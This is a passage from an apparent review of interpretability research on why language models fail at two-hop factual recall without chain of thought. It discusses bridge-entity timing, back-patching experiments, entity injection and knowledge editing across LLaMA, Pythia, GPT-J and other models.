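LLaMA 3 8B provides the strongest evidence that the bridge appears too late in failures. In failures, the bridge appears 3.0 layers later at t1, at layer 11.9 of 32, and the answer, where Patchscopes finds it at all, appears 3.7 layers later at t2. Layer 11.9 still seems early enough for the lookup itself, since successful queries first show the answer at layer 13.5 on average. A better explanation is that the bridge appears too late for the transfer to t2, which begins at about layer 10.2 in successful queries. Consistent with this, Patchscopes finds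 the bridge at t1 equally often in both samples, but at t2 it finds the bridge in 37% of correct queries and only 25% of failures. Pythia 12B shows a similar drop at t2, from 66% to 42%, though in that model the bridge is also less readable at t1 in failures.

In LLaMA 2 13B, by contrast, the bridge is about as readable on failures as on successes, and at nearly the same layers, at both t1 and t2 (37% against 34% at t2, first at layer 17.9 against 18.2). But the share of queries with a readable answer falls from 71% on successes to 33% on failures. Everything up to the second lookup seems normal, as expected if the model can't retrieve the second fact. The readings would be the same, though, if the model had the bridge in time and didn't use it.

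When Pythia 6.9B answers incorrectly, hardly any step looks faulty. The bridge is readable at t1 in 78% of these queries and at t2 in 67%. The correct answer is readable at t2 in 65%, at a slightly lower layer than when the model succeeds. The model seems to reach the correct answer and then output a different one.

This holds to a lesser degree for every model, since Patchscopes found the correct answer at t2 in 33 to 65% of the queries that the model got wrong. Some of these readings may be artefacts, because the second run can complete a lookup that the original run never made. But if even half of them are real, the correct answer was often present in the original run and the model still output a different one.

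### The bridge entity as a wrong answer

Liu and colleagues attribute failures more to weak recall than to timing. On MQuAKE questions, they compared correct answers with failures in which the model knew each individual fact. For two-hop questions, they had 609 correct and 420 failed cases in LLaMA 3 8B, and 233 correct and 298 failed in GPT-J. In the failed cases, entities from later hops were less often readable in the lower layers, especially at the last token. In the upper layers, the answer was often no more readable than the bridge entity. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model recalls too little about the answer early on, and that attention in the upper layers then fails to bring out the little it has recalled. This evidence is mostly correlational, so weak recall could be a symptom of some earlier fault. It does suggest, more specifically, that the bridge entity and the answer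 may compete to be the next word.

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, studied that competition directly. Their method, logit flow, traces which parts of the model raise the score of the word it predicts. It relies on the fact that each sublayer's output is a sum of many fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number that depends on the input. Yu and colleagues call each of these weighted vectors a neuron. If h is the hidden state entering a layer, v is a neuron's contribution in that layer and s is the predicted word, the neuron's importance is

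Imp(v) = log p(s | h + v) − log p(s | h),

where p is the probability obtained by projecting the vector onto the vocabulary, as the logit lens does. A neuron that raises the probability of "Maria" from 2% to 3% therefore scores log 1.5, or about 0.41.

This works for the upper layers, where neurons promote words directly. A neuron in a lower layer may matter because it activates neurons further up. To find such neurons, Yu and colleagues took the 300 most important attention neurons and computed how strongly each earlier MLP neuron activates them, weighting the more important attention neurons more heavily. Adding up the scores for each layer and token shows where the support for a prediction comes from.

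They first applied logit flow to 889 one-fact queries in LLaMA 2 7B, such as "Mozart's mother is", which the model completes with "Maria". They found four stages:

1. Entity subject enrichment: MLP neurons at "Mozart" add information about him.
2. Entity attribute extraction: attention neurons draw on that information at "Mozart".
3. Relation subject enrichment: MLP neurons at "mother" and at the last token process what has arrived from "Mozart".
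4. Relation attribute extraction: attention and MLP neurons at those same later tokens pick out "Maria".

The stages at "Mozart" match the older picture of enrichment followed by extraction. Word order makes the stages at the later tokens necessary. When the model processes "Mozart", it has not yet reached "mother", so the hidden state must be identical in "Mozart's mother is" and "Mozart's father is". It can encode both Maria and Leopold, but not which one is the answer. To check this, Yu and colleagues compared the scores of the two names in person-to-person queries. The scores separated the right parent from the wrong one at the relation and the last token, but not at the entity's name.

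The researchers tested two-hop queries such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the answer is Leopold. In 568 queries whose source, bridge and target are all people, they compared the rank of the right answer with the ranks of two wrong ones. These were the bridge entity, here Maria, and the answer to the question with its first relation left out, here Mozart's own spouse, Constanze. LLaMA 2 7B ranked the right answer highest of the three in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity in 42.4% and the other wrong answer in 5.3%. These figures add up to 100%, so they compare only the three names and don't measure how often the model would write something else.

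A model that answers "Maria" has evidently completed the first hop. Yu and colleagues found that the token for the first relation, "mother", influenced these failures much more than it influenced the correct cases. They found a similar pattern in LLaMA 3.1 8B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, and also with activation patching, which replaces a hidden state and measures the effect on the output.

Yu and colleagues think a model does worse when it relies more on the token where it worked out the bridge because too few layers remain to use that information. In their account of LLaMA 2 7B, whose layers they number from 0 to 31, layers 7 to 20 add information about an entity, and layers 20 to 31 combine that information with a relation to produce an answer. By the upper layers, the hidden state at "mother" is already close to the word "Maria", since the model would need that word if the sentence continued with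 "is". In the failed queries, attention at the end of the prompt takes in this state at about layer 28, leaving only layers 28 to 31 to combine Maria with "spouse". Those layers raise the score of Leopold, but the incoming state raises the score of Maria more, so the model outputs Maria.

Yu and colleagues say that this agrees only partly with the late-resolution account. Lateness matters in both accounts, because a state taken in at layer 28 has missed the layers that would have added information about Maria. But on their reading, the top layers still hold some of the second fact and use it, so the right answer gets some support. That would also explain why Patchscopes can find the right answer in so many failed queries.

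The evidence is biased, however, because logit flow traces support for the word the model predicts, which is Maria in the failures and Leopold in the correct cases. The model works out Maria at "mother", so that token will look important whenever the prediction is Maria. The comparison locates the source of the wrong answer, but it is less informative about why Leopold got so little support, which the late-resolution account is supposed to explain. Restricting the test to people also favours competition, since Maria is the right kind of answer to a question about a spouse. If the question asked for the currency of a composer's country, the country's name would be a less natural mistake.

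The result may not apply to Biran and colleagues' queries, because they put both relations before the song title. In Yu and colleagues' form, "Imagine's performer's spouse is", the hidden state at "Imagine" can't depend on either relation, and the second lookup can't begin until "spouse". Yu and colleagues chose this form partly because it is harder. Biran and colleagues' figures for their own word order are inconsistent across models. In LLaMA 3 8B, an attention sublayer's update ranked the predicted word first in 25.3% of failures and only 9.7% of correct queries, which fits the idea that attention copies in a wrong name. Both Pythia models show the same tendency. LLaMA 2 7B, the model that Yu and colleagues studied most closely, shows the opposite, with 14.8% of failures and 25.5% of correct queries.

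Yu and colleagues went on to build a module, called back attention, that lets lower layers draw on the states of higher ones.

### Countries and years as bridge entities

The type of bridge entity affects success more than any of the timing gaps would suggest. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tested 41 models on SOCRATES, a benchmark of 7,232 queries with 17 types of relation and four types of bridge entity. To block shortcuts, they excluded queries whose source and target entities might have appeared together in training text, and cases where a model could guess the answer. One query asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, so the bridge entity is the year 1984.

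The table shows how often two of the strongest models answered two-hop queries correctly without chain of thought, counting only queries where the model knew both facts.

| Model | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 84.5% | 5.7% | 7.6% |

The overall scores are close to the scores for years because few queries in the benchmark have a country as the bridge. Having so few also makes the country scores less certain. With chain of thought, GPT-4o got 92.8% overall, so it could combine the facts once it wrote down the intermediate answer.

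Layer timing could explain this variation if models work out countries in low layers and years in high ones. Yang and colleagues found some evidence for this when they ran Patchscopes on Mistral 7B. They could read the bridge more often when it was a country than when it was a year, and they suggest that its representation may appear too late or not at all. But their result shows how often the bridge is readable, not how early it appears, and late timing would not explain a year that never forms. The size of the gap is also hard to explain by timing. A success rate near 6% would require the year to appear too late in almost every query, whereas the delays in Biran and colleagues' averages are three layers at most.

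Yang and colleagues suggest another explanation, which they did not test. Models may have learned facts about countries together with other facts. A biography often gives someone's country of birth and then mentions its capital or language. Far fewer texts go from a person's year of birth to that year's Olympic host.

A controlled experiment makes this more plausible. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* describes an 8-layer transformer trained from scratch on invented facts. The model learned every fact individually, but its two-hop training queries used only some of them. It then had to answer queries that combined the facts in new ways. If the second fact had been the second step of a training query, the model learned to answer reliably when the first fact had also appeared in two-hop training queries, and improved late in training when it had not. If the model had seen the second fact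 only individually, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

These prompts give the source entity, then the first relation, then the second. The bridge forms at the first relation, where it is strongly readable by layer 5. Nothing at that token can depend on the relation that follows, so for a given first fact the bridge forms at the same layer whether the model succeeds or fails. A late bridge therefore cannot explain the difference. The later layers must use the bridge to find the second fact, and in this small model they learned to do this only for facts that training had required them to look up that way. If large models are similar, years may fail as bridges because the later layers have had little training in looking anything up from a year. The order of the layers would still matter, but the failure would be in the second lookup.

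Low scores on years are not a fixed limit, since a recent model can answer some questions with a number in the middle of the chain. Most of the two-hop questions in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* have a number as the bridge, and many use it to calculate a year. One asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium, so the model has to recall 43, add it to 1900 and then recall the 1943 winner. Gemini 3 Pro got roughly half of these questions right, though its score is not directly comparable with those on SOCRATES because the two tests use different facts.

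## Back-patching: feeding a later state into an earlier layer

Failed queries differ from correct ones in several ways, so a late bridge entity may accompany a failure without causing it. Biran and colleagues tested this more directly with back-patching, which changes the timing to see whether the answer changes. If a model failed only because its representation of John Lennon appeared too late, moving that representation to an earlier layer should leave the model enough layers to retrieve Yoko Ono.

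### The procedure

Back-patching requires a prompt, a token and two layers: a source layer j and a target layer i below it.

1. Run the model on "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and record the token's hidden state after layer j.
2. Run the model on the same prompt again. After layer i, overwrite that token's hidden state with the recorded one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual for every token.
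4. Generate the answer by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token at each step.

The weights and the text stay the same. The recorded state has already been through j layers and now goes through the layers above i, so it gets j − i more layers of processing than usual. Biran and colleagues ran the experiment separately on t1 ("Imagine") and t2 ("is").

In the invented 32-layer model from earlier, the query fails if Lennon doesn't form at "Imagine" until layer 21, because only layers 6 to 20 can look up spouses. Back-patching takes the state of "Imagine" after layer 21 and inserts it after layer 5 in a second run. Lennon is then present from layer 5, attention copies him to "is" in layer 12, and layer 15 looks up his spouse. The patch has changed a from 21 to 5 in the condition a < c ≤ s. Any target layer up to 19 would work, because layer 20 could still do both the copying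 and the lookup.

Patching at "is" works differently. In the failed run, attention moves information about Lennon to "is" in layer 22, too late for the lookup. If the state of "is" is copied from layer 22 into layer 10, layers 11 to 20 may then combine that information with "spouse".

A successful repair does not prove that the bridge was late, because back-patching can also repair the other two faults. If Lennon forms in layer 15 but "is" draws on "Imagine" only in layers 12 to 14, a patch at "Imagine" from layer 15 to layer 8 solves the problem, but a patch at "is" does not, since Lennon never reaches that token. If Lennon reaches "is" in layer 12 but facts about spouses can be looked up there only up to layer 10, a patch at "is" works, but a patch at "Imagine" does not, because Lennon still reaches "is" in layer 12. Only a late bridge can be repaired at either token, so it would help to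 know which queries both patches repaired, but Biran and colleagues give the two rates separately.

### Which failures the patches repaired

The table shows the share of failed queries for which at least one pair of layers produced the correct answer.

| Model | Layers | Failed queries | Repaired at t1 | Repaired at t2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 351 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 413 | 32% | 36% |
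| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 595 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 202 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 372 | 63% | 62% |

For queries that the models already answered correctly, the figure was 100% in every model and at both tokens.

All four LLaMA models did better with patches at t2, which Biran and colleagues take as a hint that the steps at the last token fail more often. But the difference is under two points in two of those models, and both Pythia models did better with patches at t1.

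Biran and colleagues also mapped which pairs of layers worked. Each cell of their map for LLaMA 2 13B gives one pair's share of all successful patches, not that pair's success rate. At t2, the successful patches mostly moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones. The late-resolution account predicts this, because the upper state contains whatever has arrived from "Imagine", and the lower layers may hold the second fact. But the pattern would look the same if the upper state already had the right answer in second place and another pass through the layers moved it to first.

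At t1, patches into high target layers almost never worked, as expected, since they leave the model few layers to finish the query. The successful source layers were mostly low, which is harder to reconcile with a late bridge. If the representation of Lennon formed only at layer 21, the state from layer 8 would not contain it, and moving that state down to layer 3 would not supply it. Biran and colleagues suggest that these patches give the model a better chance of solving the first hop. That is a different fault from a late bridge, because the first hop needed more processing than it got. The bridge may also have been present already. In LLaMA 2 13B's failures, Patchscopes first found it at layer 7.4 on average, so a patch from layer 8 might just make it available slightly earlier. Under either explanation, the bridge did not appear too late. However, LLaMA 2 13B is a poor model in which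 to look for late bridges, because its bridge appears no later on failures than on correct queries.

Comparing the models also gives little support to the idea that back-patching works by correcting lateness. If it did, it should repair the most failures in models where the bridge is most delayed. But LLaMA 3 8B has the longest average delay and the second-lowest repair rate at t1, while Pythia 6.9B has no delay and the highest repair rate.

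The repair rate more closely follows how often Patchscopes could decode the correct answer at t2 in failed queries. Ranking the six models by that share gives the same order as ranking them by repair rate at t1, though the match is looser for repair rate at t2. Six models is a small sample, and the two measurements are related, since Patchscopes also often inserts a late state into a low layer. Still, the match suggests that many patches help the model produce an answer it had nearly reached. Liu and colleagues similarly interpret back-patching as making up for weak recall in the lower layers.

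### The best of 496 attempts

Biran and colleagues count a query as repaired if back-patching between at least one pair of layers gives the right answer. A 32-layer model has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs with the target layer below the source layer, so each query gets up to 496 chances. A 40-layer model has 780 pairs and an 80-layer model has 3,160.

Suppose that each pair had a 0.1% chance of producing the right answer, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in a 32-layer model would be

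1 − 0.999^496 ≈ 0.39,

or about 39%, which is roughly the repair rate for LLaMA 2 7B and LLaMA 3 8B at t1. This is only an illustration. Neighbouring layers hold similar states, so patches between them tend to succeed or fail together, and the real number of independent chances is much smaller. The same assumption would also predict 96% for LLaMA 3 70B, far above the actual 57 or 58%. The number of attempts therefore doesn't explain the results on its own, but a repair rate of 40% is compatible with a very low success rate for any particular pair.

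Back-patching could produce the right answer by luck more easily than a random guess among all possible names would. If Yoko Ono is already one of the model's leading candidates, any disturbance that weakens the wrong answer might make hers the top name, whether or not it affects the model's representation of Lennon.

The 100% on correct queries has the same weakness, so it does not show that back-patching is harmless. A patch from layer 2 to layer 1 probably changes very little, so at least one of a query's 496 patches will almost always preserve an answer that was already correct. The score would still be 100% even if the other 495 patches all made the answer wrong.

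Several controls would help to separate the explanations:

- Choose one pair of layers using some of the queries and test it on the rest, counting the correct answers it breaks as well as the failures it repairs.
- Give a different treatment the same number of attempts. This could be random noise that disturbs the hidden state as much as a patch does, or a few hundred answers sampled from the unpatched model.
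- Insert the state from a prompt about a different song. If the patch works by supplying the bridge, the model should now name the spouse of that song's performer.
- Keep the inserted state fixed through the layers between target and source, so that it is available earlier but gets no extra processing.
- Compare queries in which Patchscopes found the bridge late with queries in which it found the bridge early. The late-resolution account predicts more repairs in the first group.

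Biran and colleagues present back-patching as a method of analysis and say it is "not a practical inference method", since only some patches give the right answer and picking them out requires already knowing that answer. Their repair rates are therefore an upper limit on what any rule for choosing a single pair of layers could achieve at the patched token. They add that back-patching could become practical if someone found an efficient way to choose the layers in advance, but that chain of thought would be far more effective for the best performance.

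### Ambiguous words

Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, ran versions of two of these controls on another kind of error. One of their prompts is "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank." followed by a question about whether the bank is a geographical feature. The model has to work out at "bank" that the word means a riverbank before the words of the question draw on that meaning. This requirement corresponds to the first half of the condition, a < c. Lepori and colleagues call a failure to meet it a race condition, a programming term for a fault that arises when parallel processes finish in the wrong order.

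They made the task harder by adding unrelated sentences. Each case had two yes-or-no questions with opposite answers, and the model had to get both right, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. In two more sets of questions, the text gave a country's capital a new name or implied that someone in a given profession was a man or a woman. The main model was Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, and the results were similar in LLaMA 2 13B and the smaller Gemma 2 2B.

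In Gemma 2 9B, blocking attention to the sentence with the clue reduced accuracy only when it was done in about the first half of the layers. By about layer 20, the state of the last token began to show which answer the model would give, so a meaning that forms at "bank" after that layer comes too late to affect the answer. The unrelated sentences also meant that a Patchscopes prompt could read the right meaning from "bank" only at a later layer.

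Lepori and colleagues then back-patched the ambiguous word, searching over pairs of layers separately for each pair of questions. This improved Gemma 2 9B's accuracy by more than 30% on a version of the task where it had scored 50%. Accuracy also rose on the other two sets of questions.

Lepori and colleagues next tried a frozen variant, inserting the later state at every layer from the target up to the source. This isolates the effect of timing. The words before "bank" cannot depend on it, so from the source layer upwards the state of "bank" is exactly what it was in the original run, and the only difference is that later words can use that state sooner. Frozen patches helped about as much as ordinary ones, and the researchers conclude that the gain comes from the order of the steps, not from extra processing.

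This conclusion has a small exception at layers 2 and 4, where inserting late states with ordinary patches worked better than with frozen ones, so extra processing helped there. Inserting late states into the lowest layers also often reduced accuracy, especially with frozen patches.

As a baseline, they added random noise to the word's state, equal to 1% or 5% of its size, with ten draws at each strength in every second layer up to the middle of the model. This helped only slightly, even with about 200 attempts per pair of questions, so making many attempts is not enough by itself. But replacing a state from layer 4 with one from layer 25 changes it far more than 5% noise does, so the baseline doesn't show what an equally large random change would achieve.

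Many single pairs of layers gave modest improvements, but none came close to the gain from searching separately for each case. Lepori and colleagues think different questions need different pairs of layers. The search could also be inflating the gain, particularly with yes-or-no questions, because if a model answers "yes" to both questions, only one answer has to flip.

The frozen variant could test the late-resolution account directly. If the finished state of "Imagine" were available from layer 5 without further processing, and the model then answered "Yoko Ono", the earlier availability would have to be the cause. This test is impossible at t2 because no words follow "is", so freezing its state would leave the first word of the answer unchanged. Repairs at t2 must therefore come mainly from processing the state again in lower layers. Those layers might look up Lennon's spouse, but other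 kinds of processing could also help. *Racing Thoughts* can't settle this, because its questions about "bank" don't require the model to recall a second fact.

More processing can be useful in itself. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) runs a block of layers repeatedly on the same hidden state in trained models, without changing their weights, and reports modest but consistent gains on several benchmarks. However, when *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) back-patched image tokens repeatedly, accuracy fell after the first round in all but one of the tested combinations of model and task.

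### One pair of layers for every question

In *Auto-Patching*, Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025) came closest to a practical test of back-patching on two-hop questions. They ran LLaMA 2 7B on 1,024 questions from MuSiQue and always copied the state from layer 15 into layer 8, out of 32 layers. They used a trained classifier to choose which tokens to patch, based on each token's state. The model answered 18.5% of the questions correctly without patching, 23.6% with it and 27.4% with chain of thought.

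The classifier selected all but one or two tokens per question for patching, leaving out tokens such as a full stop or the marker at the start of the text. The experiment therefore mostly shows what happens when nearly the whole prompt gets a second pass through layers 9 to 15. After subtracting any correct answers that the patches broke, the gain of 5.2 points amounts to about 6% of the questions the model had answered incorrectly. Biran and colleagues' search repaired 41 to 42% of failures in the same model. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Jan and colleagues did not limit their test to questions whose separate facts the model knew. But a large gap would be expected if much of the search's success came from picking the best pair after seeing the results.

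Jan and colleagues also varied the layers in a smaller test with 128 questions, keeping the source five layers above the target. Patches worked best when the source was around layer 10 to 12. In Biran and colleagues' failed queries, the bridge first became readable in this model at layer 9.1 on average, just below the best source layers. This fits the idea that a patch helps once the bridge has formed, though layer 9 is not late in a 32-layer model.

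Tests of back-patching should count the cases it makes worse as well as those it improves, as an experiment on models that take speech as input shows. When the words in a recording conflicted with written text, the models tended to follow the text, and earlier work had reported that back-patching reduced this tendency. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the effect on a rebuilt version of the task, using the published layer settings. The patches changed the outcome in 26 of 300 cases, improving 14 and worsening 12. Counting only the improvements would have made back-patching look effective. The researchers draw no broader conclusion from the null result, and the task doesn't involve two-hop recall.

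### Supplying the bridge entity directly

Back-patching does not require knowing the bridge entity in advance, and at t2 it does not require knowing how the prompt is built either. It is therefore more general than earlier repairs, but it is harder to tell what a successful patch has supplied than with methods that insert a known entity.

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Memory Injections*, added the name of the bridge entity to a model's internal state. Their main example is "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of", where the bridge is the Great Barrier Reef and the answer is Australia. Let b be a vector with a 1 for each token in the bridge's name and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. If u is the output of the attention sublayer in a chosen layer, the injection changes it to

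u′ = u + τ Wᵀb,

where W is the matrix that the logit lens uses to turn hidden states into token scores, and τ sets the strength. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the name in the opposite direction, from tokens to a vector the size of a hidden state.

Sakarvadia and colleagues tried every layer with strengths from 1 to 15. The best layer was 6 or 7 in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, and 8 or 14 in GPT-2 Large, which has 36. At the best settings, the probability of the right answer rose by 45 to 424% on average, depending on the model and the set of questions. Common words chosen at random mostly lowered that probability and never raised it by more than 18%. The best layers were near the middle or lower, which is consistent with the idea that a bridge added near the top comes too late.

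The largest increase is less impressive than it sounds because it started from a very low probability. On the 1,000 automatically generated prompts that produced it, GPT-2 Small initially gave the right answer an average probability of 0.09%. The average was 0.07% on the one-fact versions, so the model could barely recall the facts it was supposed to combine. The 106 handwritten prompts are a better test, with gains of 45% and 68%. Even there, adding "Great Barrier Reef" might make "Australia" more likely just because the two often appear together, and a comparison with random common words cannot rule this out.

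The repair in Ghandeharioun and colleagues' Patchscopes paper required knowing which words described the bridge, but not the bridge's name. For "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", they ran the description of the company through the model separately and took the state of its last token, which should represent Microsoft. They then inserted this state at the end of "The current CEO of" and let the model continue.

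On 46 queries whose separate facts Vicuna 13B knew, patching raised accuracy from 19.6% to 50%. The success criterion was again generous, because a query counted as correct if any of the 40-layer model's 1,600 combinations of source and target layer worked, while the unpatched model had one attempt. Chain of thought scored 35.7%, but the model had only 20 tokens to reason and answer. The pattern across layers is more informative than the totals. States from most source layers worked when inserted at layers 6 to 16, and insertions at later layers were less effective. Ghandeharioun and colleagues think that by then the model has already processed the relation, here "CEO", and can no longer apply it to the new entity.

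*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) gives the best evidence on timing. Shi recorded a model's state for the bridge entity in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Japan", then inserted it into a two-hop question at the last token of the phrase describing the bridge, which corresponds to t1. Insertions at layers 2 to 10 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B, and at layers 6 to 12 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%. Naming the entity in the question gave 22–34%, so inserting the state achieved most of the gain from naming it. Insertions at late layers failed, although Qwen2.5 7B still used the bridge until about layer 24.

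Shi also tested whether the inserted entity had to be the right one. Models learned new facts by fine-tuning, for example that a person was now a citizen of Japan, and then had to name the head of state of that person's country. With ordinary fine-tuning or several existing alternatives, they answered 21 to 28% of 213 such questions correctly. Inserting the hidden state for the new entity at a single layer raised this to between 35 and 55%, depending on the model. When the old entity or an unrelated one was inserted instead, the models answered at most 20% correctly.

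In models without the fine-tuning, replacing only the bridge with the new entity led to the answer that follows from it in 57 to 68% of cases. This is much stronger evidence that models use the bridge than being able to read it from a hidden state. It also shows that the bridge has to be in place by roughly the middle layers.

The success of the insertion doesn't show that late bridges cause most ordinary failures, because it would work just as well if the bridge had never formed. Even with the right entity in place early enough, the models still failed on 32 to 43% of the questions, although they gave 86 to 91% of the second facts correctly when asked for them separately. An earlier bridge would not have fixed many of those failures, so the second lookup must sometimes fail too.

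## Whether the second fact is missing from the later layers

The late-resolution account requires both that the model resolves the bridge entity late and that the layers after that point lack the second fact. Biran and colleagues suspected that these layers lack it, but their measurements do not test this directly.

### A small model with facts in the wrong layers

The clearest case of a second fact being out of reach comes from a model small enough to analyze in detail. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 facts about an invented world, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. They randomly split the facts into a large group (95%) and a small one (5%). The model saw every fact individually, along with many two-hop queries built from the large group (7.2 for each fact in the main run) but none built from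 the small group. Each query consisted of three tokens, for the source entity and the two relations, and the model had to predict the target entity.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model got over 99% of its training examples right but at most 9.2% of new combinations of large-group facts. After about 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of those new combinations right too. Researchers call this delayed jump from memorising to generalising "grokking". The model scored zero on combinations of small-group facts, even after 2 million steps.

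To find out how the model answered, Wang and colleagues read its hidden states with the logit lens and measured their influence with causal tracing, which has three steps:

1. Run the model on a query and record its hidden states.
2. Change one token, such as the first relation, so that the model gives a different answer, and record the hidden states again.
3. Repeat the original run with one hidden state replaced by its counterpart from step 2, and check whether the answer changes.

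The share of the 300 queries in which the answer changes measures how much the answer depends on that state. In the resulting circuit, the state at the first relation contains the bridge entity by layer 5 of 8, while the state at the second relation still contains that relation. The later layers combine the two to produce the target.

Even before the model could generalise, the bridge entity was readable from the layer 5 state, but changing that state had very little effect on the answer. The model had probably memorised each training query as a whole at that stage. During grokking, the layer 5 state affected the answer more as the upper layers learned to perform the second hop.

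Wang and colleagues explain the change by counting what the model must store. In the main run, memorising everything means storing 40,000 single facts and about 274,000 two-hop answers. The circuit stores at most 80,000 items. It holds the 40,000 facts in the lower layers and, in the upper layers, a second copy of those used as second hops. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours the more compact solution. Stronger weight decay made the model generalise sooner, as this explanation predicts.

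The same reasoning explains the zero. A small-group fact never served as a second hop in training, so nothing pushed the model to copy it into the upper layers. Wang and colleagues confirmed that layer 5 held both the bridge entity and the second relation in the failed queries, as in the successful ones. In terms of the condition a < c ≤ s, the bridge entity forms and moves early enough, but no later layer s holds the second fact.

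They inferred the missing copy and did not search the upper layers for it, but a second task supports the inference. The model had to compare two entities on an attribute such as age. It looked up both ages in the lower layers, side by side, and compared them in the upper ones. In this task it also succeeded with facts that it had seen only individually, because it never needed them higher up. (Letting the upper layers reuse the lower layers' weights also makes the failed two-hop queries solvable, though slowly.)

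Both facts in the failed queries came from the small group, so either could have caused the failures. The similar experiment in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* varied the two facts separately and found that the second determined the outcome.

Results from this model confirm the late-resolution account's claim about storage. Some facts are stored only in the lower layers, and a bridge entity that forms above those layers forms too late for the model to use them. But the bridge entity forms at the same depth whether the model succeeds or fails. The outcome depends on whether training favored storing a second copy of the fact in the upper layers. In a pretrained model, too, the upper layers may hold only some kinds of fact.

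### Weaker signs of the second hop in LLaMA 2

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for each hop separately in LLaMA 2 7B, 13B and 70B. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

For the first hop, they used the logit lens to score the first token of Wonder's name at the end of the phrase that describes him. They then swapped in another song, such as "Thriller", and compared the scores. If the model is not working out who the singer is, the original song should give the higher score about half the time. At the best layer, the original song gave the higher score in 71% of prompts for the 7B model, 72% for the 13B and 78% for the 70B.

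For the second hop, they nudged the hidden state x in the direction that most increases R(x), the score for Wonder's name. They then checked whether the model's output became more like its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If C measures the similarity of the two outputs, the second hop counts as present when

d/dα C(x + α∇R(x)) > 0 at α = 0.

This held in at most 64%, 65% and 61% of prompts for the three models, again compared with 50% by chance. The two tests measure different things, so the gap between 78% and 61% means little by itself. It is more informative that larger models were better at identifying the bridge entity but no better at using it. Wang and colleagues suggest that missing copies in the upper layers could be the reason.

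The second-hop result is hard to interpret, though. In the 7B model, the nudge worked most often at the next-to-last layer, which left only the top layer to do the lookup. One layer seems unlikely to complete a lookup, and the test measures only the direction of the change, so many of these successes may be slight shifts towards a similar output. Success also varied widely between types of question, which the averages don't show. When the prompt described a country by its national anthem and asked for its president, the second-hop test succeeded in over 80% of prompts at every model size. That would not happen if facts were generally missing from the upper layers.

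### Rewriting a fact in some of the layers

Knowledge editing shows more directly where facts are stored, because researchers can change a fact in some layers and see which answers change. Many editing methods adjust the MLP sublayers of a few lower layers until the model completes "The capital of Spain is" with, say, "Hartford". Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, tested one such method, PMET, on the 28-layer GPT-J. When the edited fact was the first hop, as in a question about the mayor of Spain's capital, the edited model answered 64.3% of questions correctly. When the edited fact was the second hop, as in a question about the capital of the country where Barcelona is located, the model answered 2.9% correctly.

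On a larger set of questions in which the edited fact came late in the chain, the model gave the new answer 6.5% of the time and the old one 41.9% of the time. If only the edited layers had stored Spain's capital, the answer "Madrid" should have mostly disappeared. Some other part of the model must still have been supplying it.

Zhang and colleagues found signs of that other source in later layers. At the last token of two-hop questions, the logit lens showed the bridge entity most strongly in layers 15 to 17 and the answer in layers 21 to 24. Reducing the bridge entity's score in the output of the MLP sublayers in layers 17 to 21 also reduced the answer's score there, while reducing an unrelated token's score had almost no effect. They therefore added a second round of editing, using two-hop prompts to change deeper MLP sublayers. The new answer rose from 6.5% to 33.4%, and the old one fell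 from 41.9% to 24.3%.

Both the depth of the edited layers and the type of prompt mattered. In a separate comparison, PMET alone scored 15.9% on multi-hop questions and the full two-round method scored 28.4%. Editing lower layers with two-hop prompts scored 15.1%, and editing deeper layers with one-hop prompts scored 17.7%. But the researchers built their two-hop prompts from the benchmark's own facts, so some of the improvement could come from the prompts' resemblance to the test questions.

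For facts like these, then, the upper layers of GPT-J hold the second fact. A bridge entity would miss it only if it reached the last token above layer 20 of 28. The bridge usually appears much earlier than that in the failures that Biran and colleagues studied, though they studied other models.

Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, describe the problem in a way that covers edits at any depth. After an edit, a sublayer with input x computes

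Wx + G(x)δ(x),

where Wx is its original output and δ(x) is the correction. G(x) is 1 if the input represents the edited entity and 0 otherwise. If Spain forms only above the edited layers, G never switches on and the model uses the old fact. An edit in the upper layers has the opposite weakness, because the model may have finished the first hop before it reaches the edited layer. Yao and colleagues found both patterns. ROME, which edits lower layers, worked less well for second hops, and WISE, which edits upper layers, worked less well for first hops.

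These results suggest that models often store a fact at more than one depth and use different copies depending on where the fact comes in the question. Experiments by Nief and colleagues, in which fine-tuned models could recall a new fact at the last token, also support this. When the researchers separated the components involved, the attention weights needed training only on the same type of task, but the MLP sublayers of the final layers needed training on the particular facts, so the facts were evidently stored in those sublayers.

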